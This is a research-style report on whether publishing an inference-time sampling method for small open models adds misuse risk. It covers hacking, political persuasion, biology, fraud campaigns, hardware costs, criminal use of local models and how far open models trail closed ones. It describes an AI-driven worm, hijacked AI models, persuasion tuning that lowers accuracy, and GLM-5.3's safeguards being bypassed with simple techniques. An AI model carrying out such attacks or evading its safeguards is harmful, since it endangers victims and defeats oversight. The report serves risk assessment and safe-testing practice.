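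AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the relevant code, explained its context and asked other models to assess it. All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD in a single reply without tools. One was GPT-OSS-20B, which activates only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. For a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, only GPT-OSS-120B recovered the full analysis. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Qwen3 32B labeled the code safe.

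After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20B the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran both versions of the code through its models three times each and added the results to the article on 9 April.

| Model | Reported a flaw in the flawed code | Reported a flaw in the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
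| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three of the six models gave the same verdict every time, whichever version of the code they saw, so their verdicts carried no information about whether this code was safe. Voting over ten attempts would not help, because the attempts all agree. Such errors become a bigger problem as the amount of code grows. In a program of 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, a model that flagged all five along with one sound function in ten would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly one report in 200 would be real.

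Fort accepts that the models were given isolated code and hints, so their scores are an upper limit on what they would achieve when searching a whole program. He concludes that the surrounding system, which narrows the search and filters the reports, matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so the conclusion suits its business, although the company published the transcripts and the unflattering results on repaired code.

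Critics replied that the models had succeeded mostly because they were given the right code in isolation. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, gave several models tools and told them to look for vulnerabilities in the files containing the two flaws. None of the models correctly identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep named the exact function. Critics also pointed out that the FreeBSD flaw is a textbook type that models have probably seen many times in training. AISLE later rediscovered that flaw with cheap models and a scaffold that narrowed the search, but did not report doing the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

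The critics are right that the first test showed only that small models can recognise some serious flaws when someone points at them. The follow-up is more relevant to a published scaffold, because a scaffold can narrow a search and a paper can describe how. AISLE's tests also left out a check available to attackers, who can run a copy of the software as often as necessary to see whether a reported flaw is real. False alarms then take up computing time instead of an expert's attention. The security researcher known as LiveOverflow reported that small models found the same flaws as large ones when run several times, but did not count the false alarms, so the cost of that approach remains unclear.

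AISLE also asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw. They reasoned fluently, but none found Anthropic's solution to the hardest step, and AISLE did not test whether their alternatives worked. Because finding a flaw and building a working attack are separate tasks, a gain on one should not count as a gain on the other.

### Political persuasion

Success at persuasion is a matter of degree, and the persuader usually cannot observe it, unlike in tasks where submitting a hidden string confirms success. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, nevertheless found that choosing among several attempts makes a small model more persuasive.

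In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model. For each conversation, the researchers instructed the model to argue for one side of one of 707 issues. Conversations averaged about nine minutes, and the researchers compared the change in participants' opinions with the change in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

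In one setup, the model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's persuasive effect from about 6 percentage points to about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved without this selection step. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect on persuasion. Choosing among drafts helped the large commercial models less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from.

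The 8-billion-parameter model relied on a chooser, a version of GPT-4o that the team had tuned through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion. Anyone copying the set-up would have to send the conversations to OpenAI, which could notice and close the account. They would also need the training data, which came from tens of thousands of paid participants. A chooser small enough to run at home might work too, but the experiments did not test one. This is a reason for the group to treat the checker as part of the method. Publishing a trained chooser would give a propagandist much more than publishing the idea of choosing among 12 replies, which gives them little.

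The persuasion result also loosens the condition about repeating failures. A first conversation with a voter can't be repeated, but the model makes its 12 attempts privately and sends only one, so a failed attempt has no consequences unless it is sent. Whether this works depends entirely on how well the chooser predicts the voter's reaction, which it cannot observe.

Changing the prompt took even less computation, since it needs no extra attempts and no chooser. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points on average, 27% more than the 8.34 points from a basic instruction to be persuasive. Some other strategies, including moral reframing, did worse than the basic instruction.

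Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. Choosing among replies lowered accuracy in the open-weight models by 2.2 percentage points. The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, since instructing a large Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. A dishonest campaign, unlike an honest one, would not count the errors as a drawback, so a test that deducts points for inaccuracy could understate the gain to a misuser.

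Three points on a 100-point scale is a modest change, though a follow-up with GPT-4o found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. The larger doubt is whether people would have long political conversations with a chatbot without being paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues identify this as the main bottleneck outside a survey.

### Missing knowledge and laboratory skill

On some tasks, a model does not succeed even occasionally because it lacks the necessary knowledge. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 models factual questions without letting them look anything up. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. Voting over 15 answers from Qwen3-8B, instead of using a single answer, did not change its accuracy on one set of questions. Voting reduced errors, but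 99.4% of the avoided errors were cases where the model declined to answer.

There is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose a question has m equally plausible answers, and let I be the amount of information that the model's weights hold about the right one. Zhao and colleagues show that any method which only queries the model gives a wrong final answer with probability of at least

1 − (I + log 2) / log m

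With 1,000 candidates and no information about which is correct, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 90%, however long the model runs. Pure guessing would actually be wrong 99.9% of the time. The limit exists because processing a model's output cannot add information that the model never had.

The proof does not cover methods that bring in outside information. Someone who can try out each guess in the real world learns from every failure, so the quality of the check matters a great deal in security. A search tool can supply facts the model lacks. On 200 questions about obscure facts, extra computing raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% with search but made no difference without it. The group's selection rule therefore poses less risk on knowledge-limited tasks than a scaffold that adds search, unless the dangerous knowledge is already in the weights.

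Laboratory work also requires physical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test, a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that simulate virus production, using a harmless stand-in. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

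Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but an attempt could take days and often gave no clear sign of what had gone wrong. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and considerable help. The trial's planners had expected 40.4% of participants with AI and 18.8% of those without it to complete the core sequence. So few did that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect.

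Written tests had suggested something different. One of the models in the trial, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone on biology tasks done at a computer. The study had only 57 participants, but the effect was large, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often outperformed the novices using them.

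Two recent papers cast doubt on a common explanation for the gap, which is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing laboratory work. If that were the whole barrier, an inference-time method would make little difference, because better text does not give people practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts of the Active Site trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

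Better selection among a model's answers might reduce wrong advice. But a novice at home has no easy way to tell good advice from bad, and choosing the most common of ten answers helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. These trials also all used large hosted models, and none tested a small model with extra attempts. A selection method for a 9-billion-parameter model probably adds little to hands-on biology today, though the evidence is indirect and the models keep improving.

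Work done on a computer is an exception. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents can do some biological design work themselves, and that experts can use them to test far more designs than before. Software can score such designs quickly and start over freely, so two of the three conditions can hold until someone has to make the design in a laboratory.

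### How to test safely

The group can learn most of what it needs without attempting anything harmful. Its proxy tasks should match the harmful task on the three conditions as well as in subject. For break-ins, it could use public hacking exercises and score them twice, once allowing ten attempts and once allowing only one, which would represent targets that keep track of failed attempts. For finding flaws, it should include repaired and sound code, or it will repeat AISLE's first mistake. For laboratory judgement, it could use a harmless set such as BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced in November 2026. The set has 100 tasks in which an agent must interpret raw data from routine experiments.

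A proxy can overstate or understate the risk. Exercises with a guaranteed solution make real attacks look easier than they are. A low score is reassuring only if the proxy is no harder than the task it represents and the testers tried seriously to raise the score. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until the score levels off, and publishing evidence that it did. Past tests have varied widely in the number of attempts allowed per task, from three in the original Cybench study to 12 in OpenAI's tests of o3 and 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since prompt refinement beat repeated sampling in Wei and colleagues' experiments, even many attempts with the same prompt can understate what an attacker would achieve. For a 9-billion-parameter model, a hundred attempts at each of a few dozen exercises is feasible, and the group should report successes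 for each exercise because an average doesn't show which ones the model never solves.

The tests should run in an isolated environment, such as a container with no internet connection and no real passwords, so that an agent that misbehaves cannot reach anyone else's system. Suvarna and colleagues started a fresh container for every attempt, which also prevents one attempt from affecting the next. The Active Site trial's equivalent physical precautions were a stand-in virus, a laboratory with a suitable biosafety rating and compulsory safety training.

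Machine-learning researchers are not well qualified to judge whether a rise from 2% to 18% on an exercise matters to a criminal, so the group should ask specialists in the relevant field. Hong and colleagues consulted a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, and a smaller group might prefer one without such ties. Experiments on people also need ethical review, which Hackenburg and colleagues obtained from three institutions.

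In biology and chemistry, an organisation that already holds a private question set can run the method and return only the scores. The group should not write dangerous questions of its own. Zhang and colleagues gave their benchmarks code names, and the researchers who collected the data could not see the answers to the private benchmarks.

Records of successful attempts need the most care. They are the best evidence that a result is real, but they can also serve as instructions or training data. Wei and colleagues found 33 such records enough to improve a model. The group could publish its scores, the number of attempts and the full logs for harmless tasks. It could keep successful logs from the security proxies on a restricted server, where reviewers and outside experts could check them on request, and delete any that nobody needs.

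## Estimating who could run the method locally, and at what cost

To use the hypothetical group's method at home, someone needs a machine with enough memory for the 9-billion-parameter model, and they need enough time to run the model ten times per task. Both requirements are easy to estimate, but the speeds, power draw and electricity price in the figures below are assumptions, because they vary by machine and location.

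### Memory

The memory that a model's weights take up, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for published weights, a 9-billion-parameter model needs 18 GB. Users can compress the model through quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer bits. It then needs 9 GB at 8 bits or 4.5 GB at 4 bits. A 30-billion-parameter model needs 15 GB at 4 bits. The 26-billion-parameter Inkling 2 Mini would take 52 GB at 16 bits, so a copy that runs on a Mac with 32 GB must use fewer bits per parameter.

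The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, because it stores some intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) to avoid recomputing them. If the model has 36 layers and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token at 16 bits, this takes about 0.15 MB per token, or 0.3 GB for an attempt of 2,000 tokens. Ten simultaneous attempts need 3 GB, which brings the total to about 7.5 GB. That fits on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory.

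Models such as GPT-OSS-20B use only part of their weights for each token. They run faster than models of the same size that use all their weights, but they need just as much memory because the next token may use a different part.

### Time and electricity

Ten attempts of 2,000 tokens each come to 20,000 tokens. A machine that generates the attempts one after another at 50 tokens a second takes 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. If it draws 300 watts, the electricity costs less than one US cent at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

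Batching, or generating several attempts at once, shortens the wait. A chip has to read the weights from memory for every token, and with a single attempt this reading usually takes longer than the calculations. Producing 50 tokens a second from 4.5 GB of weights means reading 225 GB every second. With ten attempts in a batch, each pass through the weights yields ten tokens instead of one. If this slowed each attempt to 30 tokens a second, all ten would finish in 67 seconds. Batching suits repeated sampling because the attempts are independent. It helps much less with prompt refinement, the strongest method in Wei and colleagues' hacking tests, because each new attempt depends on how the last one failed.

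Compression saves time as well as memory because the chip has less data to read. On the same machine, the 16-bit version would produce about 12.5 tokens a second and take nearly 27 minutes to make ten attempts in a row. Compression usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but extra attempts can make up for it. If rounding to 4 bits lowered the chance of success on some task from 10% to 8% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall from 65% to 57%. Thirteen attempts would bring it back above 65%, in about a third of the time that ten attempts take at 16 bits. Extra attempts cannot help if compression removes a skill altogether. The group should test its method on a 4-bit copy as well as on the full weights, because many people at home would run the 4-bit copy.

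A test suite used as the checker adds little computation. If the checker is a second small model, it has to read all 20,000 tokens, though a model reads existing text much faster than it writes new text. The second model also needs its own memory, unless the two models take turns.

The cost is negligible for a single task but grows with volume. Ten thousand tasks at 400 seconds each would occupy one machine for 46 days, compared with less than five days with one attempt per task. Batching would cut the 46 days to about eight.

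### Simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates the volume a real misuser would need for several kinds of crime. The paper, from the American policy research organisation RAND, covers models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Puri first measured how quickly such models are improving, using scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Each model's score was its average over six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. For each date, Puri took the models above a given score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. For a score of 35%, that size shrank roughly tenfold in a year. The individual benchmarks showed similar trends.

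The tenfold figure should be read cautiously. A score of 35% was modest even then, when the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. Puri consulted several online sources in May 2025, so the year measured probably ended around that time, although the paper dates from January 2026. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks. The paper attributes part of the trend to compression and agent scaffolds, but Puri recorded every model's size at 16 bits, so the curve cannot include any saving from compression, and a user who compresses a model gets that saving in addition.

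Puri based the size of each simulated campaign on a past case. One was a 2015 fraud in which impostors emailed employees of the networking company Ubiquiti, which lost more than $46 million. Another was a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 divisive tweets around the Brexit referendum. The other two were phone fraud with a cloned voice and the mass production of fake nude images for blackmail. Puri measured the computing that each piece of text, sound or imagery needs on a V100, an older data-centre chip, and multiplied it by randomly drawn campaign sizes. Puri then widened the ranges tenfold in both directions to allow for anything the simulation had missed that would raise or lower them.

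One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra (a desktop chip) could handle much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s could handle every upper estimate, and Puri found that such a cluster would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay. The comparison covers processing power and memory speed but not memory size. A 30-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs 60 GB of memory, and no V100 has more than 32 GB, so the largest models in the simulation would have to be compressed or split across chips to run on V100s.

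The table estimates how long ten attempts per message would take for campaigns with the largest text volumes that Puri considered, using the speeds assumed above. It leaves out the checker's time.

| Campaign | Largest volume | One attempt each | Ten attempts, one by one | Ten attempts, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails | 25,000 of 500 tokens | 2.9 days | 29 days | 4.8 days |
| Divisive posts | 100,000 of 100 tokens | 2.3 days | 23 days | 3.9 days |

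Puri gave both campaigns 15 to 30 days. One home machine using batching could therefore write ten versions of every message and still finish early. For live phone fraud, however, Puri allows only one or two seconds per reply. Generating ten versions of a 30-token reply would take six seconds one at a time, or one second in a batch, which would leave almost no time to choose the best and turn it into speech.

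These estimates cover the cost of producing the material, not whether it would work. Puri concedes that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size could carry out the campaigns, but adds that if they can't yet, they probably will soon. Some of the evidence is indirect. For fraudulent emails, Puri cites a study of Claude 3.5, a large hosted model, and notes that several small open models have since overtaken it in a public ranking. That ranking is based on which chat answers users prefer, so it doesn't test a model's ability to deceive an accountant.

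The simulations also leave out some of the hard steps. In the email fraud, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls the company accounts that send the messages. A disinformation campaign needs thousands of accounts that the platform doesn't shut down. Better text from a model doesn't make it easier to get or keep these accounts. The paper is good evidence that the need for computing power will not stop campaigns of this kind, which is why Puri doubts rules based on computing thresholds, but it is weak evidence that small models make the campaigns succeed.

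### Whether running costs deter misuse

Inference-time methods make every answer more expensive, which some people see as a reason to worry less about open models. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a future in which good performance requires heavy computing at each use. Free weights would then be worth less because users would still have to pay to run them. Open-weight models would be less attractive to users and less of a proliferation concern, and users with more money would get better results. Ord first made this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), writing that the change would "lower the importance of open-weight models", but softened the claim in the later version to "somewhat" lower.

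Ord also notes an important exception for someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information for a chemical or biological weapon. That person can afford to spend heavily on each task, so inference-time methods increase the number of models that are good enough for them.

The group's own figures show that the argument depends on what the misuser wants. Nine extra attempts cost about 0.6 cents in electricity and raise the chance of success from 30% to 45%. They pay for themselves if a success is worth more than 4 cents, so the electricity would deter almost nobody. Machine time can matter more, because in the time the method takes over one task, the model could try ten tasks once each and succeed at three on average. A fraudster with unlimited interchangeable targets would do better with single attempts, as long as failures have no consequences. Someone who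 needs one particular task to succeed, the person in Ord's exception, would still find the method worth using.

Some harmful tasks also need very little text. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the program ran on a local copy of gpt-oss-20b and that ESET had not seen it in any actual attack. Two days later ESET learned that researchers at New York University had built it as a prototype to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. According to the trade-press article *Much ado about nothing?*, one full run took about 23,000 tokens, which would cost about 70 cents from a commercial service. Ten times as many tokens would cost $7, far less than a ransom, or take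 about 77 minutes on the home machine.

Running time starts to matter when success is very rare or each attempt is long. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 693 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. At 2,000 tokens each, those attempts would take the home machine less than eight hours without batching. If only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, an even chance would take 32 days. An agent that operates software may use far more text per attempt, and at 100,000 tokens each, the 693 attempts would take 16 days.

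Performance plateaus are more reassuring than the cost of running the method. Ord notes that current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of extra computing can exceed, typically after the computing has grown by a few orders of magnitude. If a small model never solves a task, cheap hardware won't change that. So the group learns more about misuse by testing which harmful tasks its model can occasionally do than by calculating the cost of ten attempts.

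### What criminals have used so far

Criminals are interested in running their own models but have had limited success. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), from the research arm of a security company, describes forum users of all skill levels looking into local models to avoid content filters, account bans and surveillance. Those who tried them complained about the results. One vendor of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive" but still found commercial models useful.

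Forum users estimated that a local set-up would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train. That is far more than the cost of a laptop that can run a 9-billion-parameter model, because these users were pricing a substitute for the best commercial models. Small models already run on cheap machines, but criminals find them too unreliable. The forums are therefore less reassuring for the group than they would otherwise be. If criminals avoid small models because the output is poor, a method that improves the output makes those models more useful to them.

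Lack of skill is another obstacle. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published in July, describes self-hosting as "more aspirational than practical". It cites The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026, whose members discussed running a local model on stolen data but admitted that they didn't know how. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said hackers still mostly choose Claude and ChatGPT because open models take considerable expertise and computing resources. A group like The Gentlemen would probably get little from a written description of the hypothetical method and much more from a program that installs and runs itself.

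Attackers have used fairly small open models in real operations, but on other companies' servers. One example is LAMEHUG, a malicious program that the hacking group APT28 used against targets in Ukraine, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. According to The Hacker News (2025), Ukraine's cybersecurity agency received reports in July 2025 of emails that impersonated ministry officials and carried the program to government bodies. On a victim's machine, LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model that Wei and colleagues tested on hacking exercises, to write short commands for collecting information and documents. It reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so it needed an internet connection, and the service could have refused its requests.

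A fraud service named EvilTokens uses an even smaller model. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model extracts payment details from as many as 5,000 stolen emails, and a 70-billion-parameter model then uses the results to draft the fraudulent messages. Both run at a hosting company. The service uses the small model for the bulk work because it is cheap and good enough. A better 9-billion-parameter model might, for example, take over the drafting too, which would let such a service leave its hosting company and run everything on its own machines.

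The record probably understates local use. Investigators uncovered every operation in the March–April digest either through the attackers' own mistakes or because an AI provider was monitoring its service. No provider monitors a model on a criminal's own machine, and Check Point Research acknowledges that such operations "remain unclassified" unless the attackers make mistakes. Capable criminals also post less in open forums, so the complaints there come mostly from the less skilled. The evidence supports the view that ordinary criminals make little use of local models, but it provides almost no information about skilled criminals.

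### Stolen computing

Some misusers do not pay for their own computing, although the cost argument assumes that they do. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported in October that attackers had built an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Criminals also trade stolen logins for commercial AI services. Someone with either kind of access can make ten attempts for the same cost as one until the owner notices.

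A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), from the University of Toronto and elsewhere, describes one that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The worm runs the model on computers it has already captured, so the attacker pays nothing for each new infection. In an isolated, simulated company network, it exploited nearly three-quarters of the machines in a week without human help, according to *A new AI-powered computer worm…* (Goldman, 2026). The University of Toronto says building such a worm still takes technical expertise.

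Guan and colleagues withheld the code, the name of the model, the design of the agent's reasoning and the software that connects it to its tools. They also didn't give the worm any way to hide itself. They consulted Canadian authorities before publishing, and are working with the university on a vetting process that would let qualified researchers request the code for defensive work.

The result is harder to apply to the hypothetical group because the model's name is withheld. The team describes the model as small and able to run on a single graphics processor. But a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory can hold a 120-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes 60 GB. Readers outside the vetting process cannot tell whether the worm's model had closer to 120 billion parameters or to the 9 billion in the group's model.

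## Comparing the method with what misusers already have

A method that people can run cheaply at home adds little danger if those who would misuse it can already get better results another way. The hypothetical university group therefore has to estimate the method's marginal risk, which depends as much on the alternatives as on the method.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging what the release of a model's weights adds to existing risk. They based the steps on threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. Applied to the group's method, the steps look like this:

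1. Identify the threat. This means naming the misuse, the people behind it and their resources. "Cybercrime" is too broad. The group might choose one person with a home computer who looks for exploitable flaws in software that small companies use.
2. Describe the existing risk. Such people already have free scanning tools and other AI models, and many break-ins involve no AI at all.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as software updates, rewards for people who report flaws, and layers of protection that stop one flaw from exposing everything.
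4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk. The group compares what this person could do with the method and without it.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt. Security teams can also make ten attempts at finding flaws in their own code, and they can do it before the software goes on sale.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that the person can get the software running, or that no better small model will appear next month.

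Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. On their own, those six could not show that open models had increased the risk, though the incomplete analysis did not make them wrong.

They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for automated detection of software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had managed this with open models and because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already caused documented harm, ran on ordinary devices and let people without expertise do what used to take skill with Photoshop. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024, and the models described below have made it out of date.

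Step 4 changes most for methods, because a method may also improve open models much larger than the one in the paper. The comparison also has to include methods that are already public, such as simple voting.

Kapoor and colleagues list three limits of their framework. It offers no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release, it covers only the kinds of misuse that someone has thought of, and it cannot make developers, platforms and others coordinate.

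### Alternatives open to a misuser

Ordinary search is the oldest alternative, and it matters most where misusers mainly lack information. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Search is a weaker baseline now, since novices with large hosted models did far better at computer-based biology than novices with only the internet in the later study by Scale AI and SecureBio.

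Closed services offer the most capable models, but the provider can see the requests, and what a misuser can get depends on how well the safeguards hold. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took a cautious view of those safeguards in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which tested gpt-oss for OpenAI. They used a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests to represent what a misuser could get from a closed service. They reasoned that people can trick a model into answering or split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

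Larger open models need more memory than most home machines have, but anyone can rent the computing power. A general cloud company may not know which model a customer is running, but a specialist model-hosting company does. Cost is a minor obstacle. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. The same run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model.

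These alternatives suit different people, so the group needs a separate comparison for each type of misuser:

marginal gain = success with the person's best option, using the method − success with the person's best option without it

The following success rates on harmless hacking exercises are invented. The middle column shows ten attempts with a selection rule that was already public.

| Model and machine | Known rule | New method |
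|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, laptop | 9% | 14% |
| 27 billion parameters, gaming computer | 20% | 24% |
| Large open model, rented servers | 40% | 42% |

Someone limited to a laptop gains five percentage points, and someone willing to rent servers gains two. The group could easily underestimate these gains by comparing the 14% with the 40% that a large open model already achieves. It would then conclude that the method adds nothing, overlooking people who stay on their own machines and the gain on the large model itself. It could just as easily overestimate the gains by comparing the 14% with the 2% that the small model achieves in a single attempt, which would credit the method with a gain that anyone could already get.

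The row that matters most depends on how misusers behave. APT28 and the EvilTokens fraud service both ran open models on other companies' servers, so at least some attackers accept the risk that a host will notice them. The bottom row matters most for those attackers.

### How far open models are behind

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points.

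AISI tested only hacking skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on a company network of about 20 machines, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Overall, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

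AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and it says its results probably understate their performance slightly. This matters for the group because a published method could supply some of that effort and narrow the real gap without anyone releasing a new model.

Benchmarks can also make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is. Z.AI placed its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote its own software-engineering test, which the models could not have seen in training. GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on that test.

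The baseline moved quickly after that. CAISI found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model for hacking in June, and by mid-September Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had overtaken both. Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3 can build complete software exploits without human help, an ability they had first seen five months earlier in Claude Mythos Preview. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives Anthropic's main figures:

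| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full takeover of programs from open-source projects (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

Chance could easily explain both differences. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero on the second test. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with safeguards. They add that defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

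Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but other testers agree on the ranking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm has found for an open model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch AI's hacking index. Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months is a little longer than the five months that Anthropic's comparison implies.

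Open models also raise concerns outside hacking. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes simulated tasks in intelligence and weapons development on which open models trailed frontier models but were often still capable enough to worry the testers.

GLM-5.3 is far too large for a home machine. For models that fit on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the lag was 6 to 12 months. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

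Epoch AI's May 2026 scores allow a rough check on whether that estimate still holds. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February 2026. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes 17.5 GB and fits on such a card. Among closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in February 2025 and o3 scored 147.3 that April, which suggests a lag of 10 to 12 months. This comparison rests on one model, slightly larger than the small models discussed here, and its margin of error is wide, but it gives no sign that home users have caught up.

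### Estimating the time brought forward

Open models keep improving, so most of what a method makes possible today will be possible without it later. The harm from publishing then comes mainly from the period in between. The group can estimate that period as

months brought forward = gain in points / points of progress per month

Suppose the method adds 3 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. Open models trailed closed ones by 8 points, or four months, which suggests progress of 2 points a month. At that rate, the method would bring access forward by about six weeks.

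That rate is probably too high. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, in August 2025 and April 2026, so progress between them was closer to 1 point a month. The two rates differ because progress comes in jumps. If open models matched the best closed model yesterday and a new closed model gained 8 points today, open models would be 8 points and one day behind. Dividing the gap by the lag would give an absurd rate of 8 points a day.

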